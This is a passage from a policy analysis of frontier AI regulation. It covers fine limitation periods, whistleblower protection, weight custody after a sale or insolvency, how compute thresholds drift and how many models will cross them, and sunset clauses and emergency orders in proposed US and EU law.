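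The EU has clearer time limits. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, allows the European Commission to fine a provider within five years of a breach or, if the breach continued, of its end. A request for information or another investigative step restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court.

Suppose Northmere's breach ends on 30 June 2029. The Commission would normally have until the end of June 2034 to impose a fine. If it requests documents in March 2033, it has until March 2038. A further request in 2037 would extend this only to the end of June 2039, because of the ten-year limit. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on ai-act-law.eu, gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that has stopped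 trading could therefore still face a fine of up to €15 million, though it could pay only from any assets it has left.

Investigators may need the model as well as the records. The same EU regulation lets the Commission request access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, including any access the provider's own employees have. A developer can meet such a request only while it holds the weights, and it might delete them to reduce risk or to destroy evidence.

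A law could deal with this by requiring 30 days' notice before a developer deletes its last copy. The regulator could then test the model, or order the developer to keep it for up to six months if an investigation is open. If security costs $100,000 a year, as assumed earlier, keeping the model for six months would cost the developer $50,000. The regulator should have to give written reasons for such an order, because it keeps a dangerous model in existence.

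### Whistleblowers

Employees may be the only people who know that a company kept a secret copy or lied in its exit file, and many of them will leave when it winds down. California's new AI act gives whistleblower protections to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The act does not mention former staff, although it leaves the state's general whistleblower law in place for other employees. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the act for limiting which employees it covers and what they can report.

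The European Commission's code refers more broadly to "any person" who reports information acquired through work for the developer, which seems to include contractors and former employees. But it lists non-retaliation only as one example of a healthy risk culture. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower clause, though it would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially.

An exit rule should permanently protect anyone who has worked for the developer. It should also void any clause in a severance agreement that stops a former employee from speaking to the regulator. Both measures would place little burden on an honest company and would make false exit statements riskier.

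### Sale, merger and insolvency

The surviving company in a merger normally inherits the other company's obligations, but the buyer in an asset sale normally takes on only those that the contract or a statute assigns to it. If Northmere sold its weights in an asset sale, it would keep the duties that depend on having trained the model but could no longer protect the model.

The U.S. House bill would require a large developer to renew its disclosure statement by the day it transfers ownership of a frontier model, but it does not require the statement to name the buyer. A developer could also license a complete copy to a partner without a new filing, because ownership would not change.

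The bill may prevent states from closing this gap. It would bar states from imposing new duties on any company that "owns" a model, but its own incident-reporting duty applies only to frontier developers. A buyer that had never trained a frontier model would therefore have no federal duty to report incidents, and states could not create a new duty to do so.

The bill's emergency orders are much harder to escape. They bind a developer's affiliates, successors and assigns, and they cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. A drafter could reuse the language on successors and modified versions for residual duties, but the language on outputs would be too broad. It could impose security duties on a small company that trained its model on a frontier model's answers but never received the weights.

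After a sale, the buyer should take over the duties to secure the weights, report incidents and give investigators access. The seller should keep its records, remain liable for past breaches, and give the buyer the technical documents it needs to run the model safely. The seller's security duty should end only when the buyer has accepted that duty in writing and the seller has deleted its copies of the weights. These rules would make it harder to use a sale to avoid duties.

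Insolvency is more difficult because there may be nobody left to pay for security. Neither California's act nor the FRONTIER Act has a clause for this case. The weights may be an insolvent company's most valuable asset, so an administrator has a reason to sell them to the highest bidder. If they are worth little, the administrator may stop paying for storage, and a cloud provider would then have a frontier model on its servers that no longer belongs to a paying customer.

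The law should therefore place the security duty on whoever controls the weights, including an administrator, a lender that has seized them or a hosting company. That party could sell the weights only to a buyer that had notified the regulator and accepted the duties. If no such buyer appeared within a set period, such as six months, the regulator could order deletion. A hosting company should be able to satisfy its duty by locking the files and contacting the regulator, since it may not know what it is holding.

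Requiring the developer to set money aside, as the nuclear rule does, would help here, provided the developer did so while still solvent. Suppose the fund covered two years of security at $100,000 a year and another $100,000 for storing records. The total of $300,000 would be 0.025 per cent of the $1.2 billion Northmere spent on research in 2027. The fund would have to be protected from the company's other creditors, for example by taking the form of a bond or a letter of credit from a bank.

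### Openly released weights

A developer that publishes its weights can take down the download page, but it cannot recall the copies others have downloaded. Guarding its own copy then protects almost nothing, so the EU code is right to end the security duty once the weights are published. But the rule also creates a bad incentive, because a developer that wanted to stop paying for security could end the duty by either deleting its weights or publishing them.

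Publishing the weights should never count as exit. The developer should still have to keep records, report incidents it learns of, and answer investigators' questions about how it trained and tested the model. Other people will keep modifying the model, and the original test results may help them and the regulator understand a failure. The developer should also keep a public address for reports of dangerous behaviour and publish a warning when it confirms a report. It should not have to monitor every copy or answer for what strangers do with them, because it cannot do either.

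These duties need a fixed end because copies of the model may never fully disappear. They could end ten years after the developer's last official version, which would match the EU code's period for documentation. The developer could still be required to report incidents it happens to learn of, as it would for other models.

The FRONTIER Act's retention rule is unclear for downloadable models. The bill defines deploying as making a model available to a third party, including for copying. If the developer removes the download page but thousands of other sites still offer the model, a court could decide that deployment has ended or that it will never end. Starting the retention period from the release of the last official version avoids this problem.

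### Whether long duties discourage honest exit

Small developers may object that nobody will start a frontier model if obligations last a decade after it fails. Investors may also pay less for a company whose duties have no clear end. A developer that sees little benefit in formal exit may dissolve and leave the regulator with no one to contact.

The duties that outlast exit probably cost little for a company that deletes its weights. If storing records and paying someone to answer letters costs $15,000 a year, Northmere would spend about $96,000 between May 2031 and October 2037. That is less than 5 per cent of the $2 million assumed earlier for one year of full duties. A company that keeps its weights pays much more, but it can end that cost by deleting them.

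When the first state law took effect, there were also few small frontier developers to discourage. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026 were xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI was large. There will be more small developers as training gets cheaper. Nobody has measured how residual duties affect decisions to start or close an AI company.

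The objection is more convincing about uncertainty than about cost, because a founder can budget for ten years of storage but not for a duty that lasts until an official decides to end it. Any duty that costs money even when nothing happens should therefore end on a date the developer can calculate or after a step the developer can take. If the regulator must confirm that the duty has ended, the regulator should have a deadline for doing so.

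Under the nuclear rule, licence holders also hand over certain records before their licence ends. A similar arrangement could shorten the duty to keep records by letting a small AI developer deposit an encrypted archive with the regulator and then close. The archive should contain test results, incident records and training logs but not the weights, since a government store of old frontier models would be an obvious target for thieves.

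## Keeping thresholds current without releasing the wrong developers

A regulator that raises a threshold can release dozens of developers on the same day without reviewing any of them. If it leaves the threshold alone, the rules will cover more developers every year and officials will have less time for each. Lawmakers therefore need a way to update the threshold for entry, and a separate rule for developers who are already covered when it changes.

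### Two kinds of drift

Threshold drift is the change in what a fixed threshold captures as technology, spending and prices shift. More models exceed a compute threshold as training runs grow, but better algorithms also let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so some capable models stay below it.

Let C be the threshold, and suppose that each year developers need a times less compute to reach the same capability. After t years, matching a model trained with C operations today takes only

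C / a^t

If efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes a training run of 10^26 operations today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. A regulator that wanted to keep covering that capability would have to lower the threshold to that figure.

If the largest training runs grow g-fold each year, a threshold meant to cover the same few leading developers has to rise to

C × g^t

With fourfold growth, that is 1.6 × 10^27 after two years.

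Better estimates of both rates change these figures only slightly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the compute used in the largest runs grows 4.6-fold a year. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, uses a range of four- to fivefold. A widely used 2024 estimate of efficiency gains is that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year.

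| Yearly efficiency gain | Yearly growth of largest runs | Threshold after two years to keep the same capability | Threshold after two years to keep the same few developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 2.8 | 4.6 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^27 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^27 |

The last row is included because the efficiency estimate may be out of date. The recent acceleration that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's models may come partly from better algorithms. Erben and colleagues write that experiments to measure efficiency at the frontier are prohibitively expensive and that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly.

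In the middle row, one threshold is more than 160 times the other, so no single number can both track the leading developers and cover every model above a certain level of danger. A legislature has to decide which of these it wants. The state laws use one figure and don't settle the question.

As training becomes more efficient, models just above a fixed threshold become weaker relative to the frontier but more capable in absolute terms. If efficiency triples yearly, a model trained with 10^26 operations in two years will match one trained with 9 × 10^26 today. The models crossing the threshold then will be more capable than the ones legislators had in mind when they set it. Raising the threshold to 1.6 × 10^27 at that point would exempt models as capable as one trained with about 1.4 × 10^28 operations today, a far larger run than any the original threshold exempted.

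That might still be acceptable. Erben and colleagues point out that a capability can become less risky as society adapts, for example because other AI models help defend against it. But a regulator would need evidence of this for each danger, and an increase in the number of models doesn't provide it.

Thresholds set in money go out of date more slowly. At 3 per cent inflation, $500 million in ten years will buy what $372 million buys now. Many more AI companies may earn that much by then, but inflation alone would not make the revenue test obsolete in two years.

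A regulator can also change a compute threshold in effect by changing which compute counts toward it. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether training compute should include the work of generating artificial training data, or the part of a failed run that a developer has to repeat. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and 3 × 10^25 to generate data for it. The model exceeds the state threshold only if data generation counts. New guidance excluding it could release the developer immediately, so a change in the counting rules should go through the same procedure as a change in the threshold.

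### How many models will cross the line

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of models above several thresholds up to 2028. They started from 296 models released between 2017 and 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models, and worked in three steps:

1. They projected the world's total computing for AI, with a median growth rate of about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one.
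2. They assumed that developers would spend 40 per cent of this compute on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028.
3. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the historical pattern. In 2023, about 90 per cent of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year across 1,000 runs of the simulation, and the range that held 90 per cent of the results. Each run used different values for the uncertain quantities, such as the largest model's share of all training compute.

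| End of | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

When Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020–2023, their ranges contained every observed count, but they had fitted the model to data from those years, so the match is limited evidence of the method's accuracy. They also warn that their medians are probably too low because the database leaves out less prominent models.

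Epoch AI used a different method, based on investment in the largest run and the number of models near it, and got a similar figure of around 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027. Its estimates ranged from 10 in the less ambitious scenario to 80 in the more ambitious one, and from 61 to 528 for 2030. Erben and colleagues project a much wider range for models above 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026, from 25 to 2,007.

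Actual counts are not good enough to settle the matter. Kumar and Manning cite about 30 public models above 10^25 in April 2025, and two above 10^26. Epoch AI has since identified 33 above 10^25, but that count probably also dates from 2025, so it can't test the forecast of 77 for the end of 2026. When developers don't disclose enough about a model's training, Epoch AI estimates its compute from benchmark scores. A regulator that receives each developer's compute totals could publish a better count than outsiders can.

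There are far fewer companies than models. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two frontier developers under California's definition. A rising model count is therefore less of a problem for a regime that regulates companies than for the EU, which assigns duties model by model.

The EU also has few people for the work. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when it was about to gain powers to demand access to models in August 2026, as Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports. If the median forecast for the end of 2026 is right and providers sell all 77 models in Europe, each member of staff has about two models to watch. With a threshold of 10^26 there would be 24 models and three members of staff for every two. (Some of the models are Chinese and may never reach the European market, so the real load is probably lighter.)

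A staff shortage is a reason to change how a regulator works, but it doesn't make a model safe. Kumar and Manning suggest either combining lighter duties for less risky models with more staff, or narrowing the scope of the rules. A legislature should try lighter duties first, because the owner of a model in a lighter tier must still report its theft.

### Who can move the threshold

The EU, California and the FRONTIER Act each assign the job differently:

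| | EU AI Act | California | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | the Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | the Legislature | a Commerce Department official |
| Direction | up or down | up or down | up only |
| Review | when necessary | a recommendation every year | at least every two years |
| Usual delay | three months for objections, which can become six | until the following 1 January | at least 180 days |

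Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this by delegated act, a rule it makes itself under powers in the original law. The article gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for amendment. But if the aim is to cover a fixed capability, better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold.

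The Commission has been slow to use this power. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The Commission was due to brief member states on its plans in September 2025. Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26, because the existing one would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They also wanted a review twice a year. But by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, as Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The threshold was still 10^25 in the 27 July 2026 text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*.

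The California Department of Technology can only recommend changes. The Legislature told it to consider other governments' thresholds, the views of interested groups, and whether a definition is simple, checkable by outsiders and clear to a developer before training starts. These are good criteria for deciding which developers to cover, but none of them concerns the developers that a new definition would release, so the department could recommend a higher threshold without listing who would leave. It must also follow any federal definition as far as this is consistent with the act's purposes, so a federal increase could spread to California.

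Even if the Legislature acted quickly, its changes would lag behind the growth of training runs. If the department recommends a change on 1 January 2027 and the Legislature passes it that year, the change would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. At current rates, the largest training runs would have grown 4.6-fold over that year.

The U.S. House of Representatives' bill lets an under secretary of commerce raise the thresholds but not lower them. The official must review them at least every two years and publish the reasons for raising them or not. In doing so, the official must try to include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that don't, taking into account efficiency, the cost of training, inflation and the likely effect on companies. If the official found that new algorithms had made models of 5 × 10^25 operations dangerous, they could do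 no more under this power than leave the threshold where it is and ask Congress to act.

The bill's timetable also produces large jumps. If the first review ends two years after the bill becomes law and an increase takes effect 180 days later, the largest runs will have grown about 45-fold since enactment. An official who wanted to catch up would then have to release many models at once. Smaller, more frequent increases would release fewer developers each time, so each would be easier to check. If reviews took place every six months, the threshold would need to roughly double at each one to keep pace with the frontier.

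### The computer thresholds of the 1990s

The US government went through a similar cycle with exports of powerful computers. It measured them in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS, and required a licence to export anything above a set level to certain countries. For military buyers in a group of countries that included China and Russia, the level rose as follows:

| Announced | Licence needed above |
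|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Civilian buyers in those countries had a higher limit until August 2000, when the administration merged the two limits. The military limit rose 95-fold over the whole period, slightly more than doubling each year on average. AI training runs have been growing about twice as fast.

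In 1997 Congress, worried about exports to weapons programmes, required companies to notify the government before exporting computers above 2,000 MTOPS to certain countries. The president could raise that threshold only after sending Congress a justification and waiting 180 days. The wait was too long to keep up with the market. An increase announced in July 1999 took effect in January 2000, and the administration announced the next one within weeks. Later in 2000, Congress cut the waiting period to 60 days.

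The General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, criticised the increases several times between 1998 and 2002. Officials had argued mainly that faster machines were already widely available, or soon would be. The auditors found that officials had not properly analysed what military work foreign buyers could do with the machines about to be released. They also thought MTOPS had become a poor measure, because a buyer could link many small computers, each below the limit, into one powerful system. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with a measure of floating-point speed that gives different weights to different kinds of processor.

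Wide availability was a fair argument about computers, since a licence achieves little if the buyer can get the same machine elsewhere. The argument also applies to AI models that anyone can download, but not to a model whose weights only one company holds. An AI regulator that raises a threshold should therefore publish an account of what the models it releases from oversight can do, since the auditors found this missing.

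### Developers already covered

Suppose the FRONTIER Act becomes law and the under secretary raises the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations on 1 January 2029. Northmere's model used 2 × 10^26 operations, so that day it stops being a frontier model and Northmere stops being a frontier developer. Northmere must still file any report it already owes, but it no longer has a duty under the bill to guard the weights or report a theft, even though it is still selling the model.

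Many other companies would leave with it. Going by the medians in Kumar and Manning's forecast, 81 models will be above 10^26 at the end of 2028, and 54 of them will be below 10^27. Raising the threshold tenfold at that point would release those 54, two-thirds of the models in the regime.

A safer rule is that a higher threshold changes who enters, while a developer already inside leaves by the ordinary exit test. In terms of the earlier formula, a developer leaves at time t if

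m(s) < X(s) for every moment s from t − T to t

where X(s) is the exit threshold in force at moment s. The only change is that X can now vary over time, so the regulator judges each training run by the threshold that applied when it took place.

Suppose a developer finishes a run of 3 × 10^26 operations in January 2028, with a 24-month lookback period and an exit threshold at half the entry threshold. In November 2028 the entry threshold rises to 10^27 and the exit threshold to 5 × 10^26. If the new figures applied to past runs, the developer would leave that November, but under the formula it leaves in January 2030. It still benefits from the increase, because another run of 3 × 10^26 in 2029 would not restart the 24-month period.

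Companies have a strong objection to this. A rival that carries out its first run of 3 × 10^26 operations in 2029 would have no obligations, while the older model would remain under supervision. Yet the rival's model would probably be more capable and more dangerous, because it would be trained with a year's better algorithms.

Testing can deal with much of this unfairness. Before an increase takes effect, the regulator could list every covered model that falls between the old threshold and the new one, and test each for the dangers the law names. Developers whose models pass could leave on the day of the increase. If an old model fails, the regulator should postpone the increase or choose a lower figure, because newer models with the same compute are likely to be at least as capable. The list will be short if increases are small, and a delay of 180 days before each one takes effect gives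 officials time to test the models.

While a model is waiting to be tested, the developer should not have to meet every requirement. Yearly audits of the training programme could end as soon as the threshold rises, while the duties to secure the weights and report incidents continue until the model passes the test or the developer deletes it.

Lowering a threshold can instead capture the wrong developers. Because the state laws cover anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, a cut to 10^25 would turn a company that trained a 2 × 10^25 model in 2024 into a frontier developer, even if it deleted the model years ago. Erben and colleagues similarly treat a reduction as a last resort because it could cover large numbers of old models unless the law also set a date condition. A lower threshold should apply only to runs that begin after a notice period and to older models that a developer still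 holds. Most training runs last two to six months, so 180 days' notice would let nearly all those under way finish under the old rule, but it would also give developers time to rush through a new run.

The European Commission can designate a single dangerous model that falls below the threshold, which is better than lowering the threshold for every developer. California gives its officials no such power. Any legislature that lets its regulator only raise a threshold should also let it designate individual models.

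### Thresholds that move by themselves

Some drafters would avoid repeated updates by tying coverage to the frontier. In one version that Kumar and Manning describe, every three months the regulator would identify the largest model trained so far and cover any new model trained with at least a tenth of its compute. Their median forecast is that 14 to 16 models a year would qualify from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 per cent range of 6 to 35. The median stays roughly level over that period, whereas it climbs under a fixed threshold.

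Such a rule works much less well for exit. If coverage depends on having at least 1/k of the compute of the largest run, and the largest run grows g-fold each year, the model that holds the record today falls out after

ln k / ln g

years. With k = 10 and g = 4.6, that is 18 months. A smaller model leaves sooner. Suppose the largest run in August 2027 used 10^27 operations, five times as many as Northmere's. Northmere's model would drop out when the record reached 2 × 10^27, in about February 2028, four months after going on sale. Nothing about Northmere would have changed, and a rival's training run would have released it.

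Erben and colleagues also warn that leading laboratories might time their disclosures to move the threshold. Publishing a threshold of exactly one-tenth of the largest run would also reveal that run's size to every competitor. The regulator could reduce both problems by following the general trend in training compute instead of one company's latest run, and by rounding the result. It should use the moving threshold only for entry, so that a model stays covered until its own developer meets the exit test.

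In *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado proposes defining frontier AI by its capabilities. Congress would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that evaluates AI models, to develop the definition with industry and update it regularly. The definition would cover small models that gain their abilities from larger ones. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs and gets much of the same behaviour with a fraction of the compute. New York's act at first covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed that coverage.

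A capability definition can still change over time, depending on its wording. The EU compares models with the most advanced ones, so a model can fall out of the class because others improve, even if it is as dangerous as before. A test of whether a model gives real help to someone designing a pathogen doesn't change as other models improve, and only a test of that kind gives a good reason to release a developer.

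Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that anyone can write capability triggers well enough yet. Experts disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and a law that applies only once a model is clearly dangerous gives up the early warning that regulation is meant to provide. These are serious objections to using capabilities for entry, but they have less force at exit, because the model is already finished and a developer that can't get a clear result stays covered for longer.

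They prefer a threshold based on a company's spending, which avoids most of the arithmetic in this section. They count five to ten US companies at the frontier, and a spending test would keep covering roughly that group however many models those companies released. Regulators would also avoid disputes over what counts as training compute. But a company can still hold a dangerous model after its spending has fallen. Northmere, for example, would fall below a $1 billion spending threshold while still selling its model. A small team with better algorithms may also never spend enough to be covered.

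Spending is therefore a good way to decide which companies owe company-wide duties, such as a safety framework, and the spending threshold needs updating only every few years. Compute is still the best early sign that a new model deserves attention, and a regulator can raise that threshold in small steps as long as the change applies only to entry. A developer should never leave oversight on either figure alone while it holds an untested model. If a legislature adopts only one of these protections, it should require the regulator to publish, before any increase takes effect, a list of the developers it would release. The list takes little work to draw up, and outsiders would have 180 days to object to a name on it.

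## Writing a sunset that forces a decision

Unlike a raised threshold, which releases the developers just below it, a sunset on the law itself releases every developer on the same day. Lawmakers accept that risk because an approaching expiry date may make them review the evidence and decide again. Whether the date has that effect depends on what expires and on what happens if nobody acts.

| What expires | Whom it releases | What the date is for | Who renews it |
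|---|---|---|---|
| a statute | everyone it covers | making lawmakers ask whether the rules work | the legislature |
| a designation or listing | one company, model or kind of product | making officials check that the facts still hold | the regulator |
| an emergency order | one developer, from a ban or restriction | keeping a hasty measure from becoming permanent | the official who issued it |

The term should match the time it takes to gather evidence. Officials who stop a dangerous model may act on a few days' evidence and will know much more within weeks, so an emergency order should have a short term. A law that requires regular audits needs several years to produce useful results. If it expires sooner, legislators have to judge it on little more than they knew when they passed it.

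### Three years, counted from enactment

In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors, and would bar states from regulating the development of AI models. All three provisions would end three years after enactment "unless Congress acts to reauthorize it". The bar on state regulation could displace the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

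All three provisions end on the same day, but they don't start together. Suppose a bill with these terms became law on 1 January 2027.

| Date | Federal duties | State laws on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | reports on newly released models | barred |
| by 30 June 2027 | incident reporting, once the government opens a channel for it | barred |
| by 1 January 2028 | safety frameworks and the first audits | barred |
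| 1 January 2030 | all end unless Congress renews them | allowed again unless Congress renews the bar |

The states would lose their power for three years, while developers could wait until the second year to publish a framework or hire an auditor. Congress would also have little evidence when deciding whether to renew the law. The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that would run the system, must report to Congress by 1 January 2028 and every year after. The first report could arrive before any auditor had finished work, and the third could arrive on the day the law expired. Congress would therefore have to rely mostly on the report due on 1 January 2029, which could draw on about a year of audits.

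Because each provision has its own sunset, Congress could renew one and let another lapse:

| Congress renews | Federal duties after 2029 | State duties after 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| the duties and the bar | yes | no |
| only the duties | yes | yes, with some overlap |
| only the bar | no | no |
| neither | no | yes, if the state laws revive |

Renewing only the bar is the worst outcome for safety, since developers would have no duties of this kind to anyone. This outcome is plausible. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, recalls that Obernolte supported a 2025 moratorium that would have overridden many state AI laws and replaced them with "essentially nothing".

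If neither is renewed, the state laws should in principle become enforceable again, because a federal bar normally suspends a state law without repealing it. But the draft also forbids states to "continue in effect" such laws, so a developer might argue that the laws had ended permanently. New York might also have closed its AI office by then.

Two smaller clauses could undermine a renewal. The section that sets up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation also ends after three years, and its sunset does not mention reauthorisation. If Congress renewed only the duties, developers might have to send reports to a director whose office no longer existed. The Commerce Department's power to write rules on transparency has its own three-year limit. If Congress overlooked that limit in a renewal, the department could be left unable to update its rules, except to correct clerical errors.

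A drafter could prevent the worst outcome by adding one sentence that limits the bar on state laws to the period when the federal duties are in force. Companies that want to keep the bar would then have a reason to support renewing the duties, and people who want federal duties might accept the bar in return. But a dispute over one could end both, so the law should also confirm that the suspended state laws would then take effect again.

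### What the FRONTIER Act dropped

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the earlier draft. Only the Act's emergency orders expire; the duties, the bar on state laws and the regulator's powers have no sunset. The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan does not mention the change.

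If the duties are permanent, developers won't all be released from them just because Congress missed a deadline. A permanent bar on state laws is harder to justify, even though the new bar covers fewer subjects. Bullock, writing about the draft, worried that Congress might lock in a 2026 framework indefinitely, because state laws have so far been much easier to pass than federal ones. He also expected the draft's bar to block stronger state laws that would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029. His concern is stronger for a permanent bar. A safer bill would keep the duties until Congress repealed them and set an end date only for the bar.

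Companies would object that they had accepted permanent duties in exchange for temporary relief from state laws. Linking the two provisions partly addresses this objection, because the states would remain barred if Congress found the federal system good enough to renew.

### Emergency orders

Emergency orders under the U.S. House bill can restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary of Commerce first issues a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before that order, unless the danger is too immediate to allow it.

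A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and rule. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. Even if the Secretary upholds the order, it lapses seven days after the ruling or on day 45, whichever comes first. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with a full written finding before then.

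A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding "based on the facts as they exist at the time". Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March and the developer waits until the last day to ask for a hearing.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | the provisional order takes effect |
| 11 March | last day to ask for a hearing |
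| 10 April | last day for the Secretary to rule |
| 15 April | the provisional order lapses, so this is the last safe day for a final order |
| 14 July | the final order lapses unless renewed |
| 12 October and 10 January | later renewals fall due |

Keeping the model restricted for a year would require four written findings. This is a good use of a sunset because the restriction lapses if officials do nothing, and they cannot use an old finding to support a new order. The 45-day limit also matters because courts generally could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one.

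The weakness is that only five days separate the ruling from the lapse in this example. A final order is possible only while a provisional order is in effect, and the Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order over the same activity unless the facts are materially different. The bill also bars every other federal official, including the president, from restricting the model on the same grounds by other means. If the department missed the 15 April deadline through a clerical error, a model that everyone agreed was dangerous could go back into use. A drafter could let a court extend a provisional order once, for up to 14 days, if the Secretary had held the hearing on time.

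The bill sets no limit on the number of renewals, and the same official makes every finding. It does require the Secretary to send each order to Congress within three days and to publish final orders and renewals, with redactions. As a further safeguard, it could require an independent panel's agreement after the third renewal, when the emergency would be almost a year old.

The government has already restricted a frontier model without such a procedure. Bullock recounts that on 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from public use. He takes no firm view on whether the decision was wise, but criticises the lack of due process. A company in that position needs to know when the order ends and what would end it sooner.

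### A listing that has to earn its renewal

US export rules have a temporary category, 0Y521, for products that the control list does not yet cover. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau behind the 2024 reporting proposal, can use it for a product that may give a significant military or intelligence advantage. The listing lasts one year. BIS can extend it twice, for a year each time, but only if the US government has proposed that the relevant international export-control group adopt the same control. After that, BIS can extend the listing only if the under secretary in charge decides that national security or foreign policy requires it. Otherwise the product moves to a residual category, where exports mostly need no licence.

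In January 2020 BIS used this category to control software specially designed to train neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images and similar data. Exporters needed a licence to send it to any country except Canada. BIS extended the listing in January 2021 and again in January 2022, which took it to January 2023, the ordinary three-year limit.

The condition on extensions is the most useful part. BIS can't extend a temporary control just by repeating its original reasons, because the government must also have taken a step towards a lasting one. An AI regulator that designated a single model could face a similar condition. It might have to finish testing the model in the first year and propose a general rule for similar models before a second extension.

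But the condition measures the government's effort rather than the software's danger. Other countries may be slow to agree to a control for reasons unrelated to the software, and the control then ends unless the under secretary makes an exception. An unfavourable test result should be enough to continue a frontier model's designation, whether or not the regulator has finished the general rule.

### Two laws that lapsed

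From 2007, the US government required high-risk chemical facilities to protect themselves against terrorists. Congress created the programme as a temporary measure and renewed it several times. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but the bill needed unanimous consent to pass quickly in the Senate. One senator, Rand Paul, objected, and the authority expired that month.

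About 3,200 facilities still held dangerous chemicals, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could no longer require security plans, inspect sites or check workers' names against the terrorist watch list. The agency had been carrying out about 160 inspections a month and said that more than a third found at least one security gap. A year later, Congress had not restored the authority. At the earlier rate, the agency would have carried out about 1,900 inspections in that year and probably found gaps in more than 600 of them. Some owners may have kept up their security voluntarily, but the agency had lost its main means of checking.

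Frontier AI has the same problem. If the duties in the June draft expired on 1 January 2030, Northmere would still be running its model and holding the weights, but it would no longer have a federal duty to report a theft.

The second law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects companies that tell the government or each other about cyber threats. It limits their liability, gives them antitrust protection and keeps what they share from public release. The act had a ten-year term and expired on 30 September 2025, the night the government shut down for lack of funding. Lawmakers had tried several times to extend it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Threat Information-Sharing Law Lapses as Shutdown Begins* (2025).

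| Date | What happened | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | the act expired | none |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress revived it until 30 January 2026 | 11 weeks |
| 30 January 2026 | it expired again | none |
| 3 February 2026 | Congress renewed it until 30 September 2026 | 8 months |
| September 2026 | the House approved an extension to 11 December 2026 | 10 weeks |

The November bill changed only the act's end date, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) explains. The White House wanted a ten-year renewal, but some members of Congress resisted. The February bill also changed only the date, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. The deadlines forced Congress to vote but did not change the law's substance. The June AI draft, among other proposals, would have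 updated the law.

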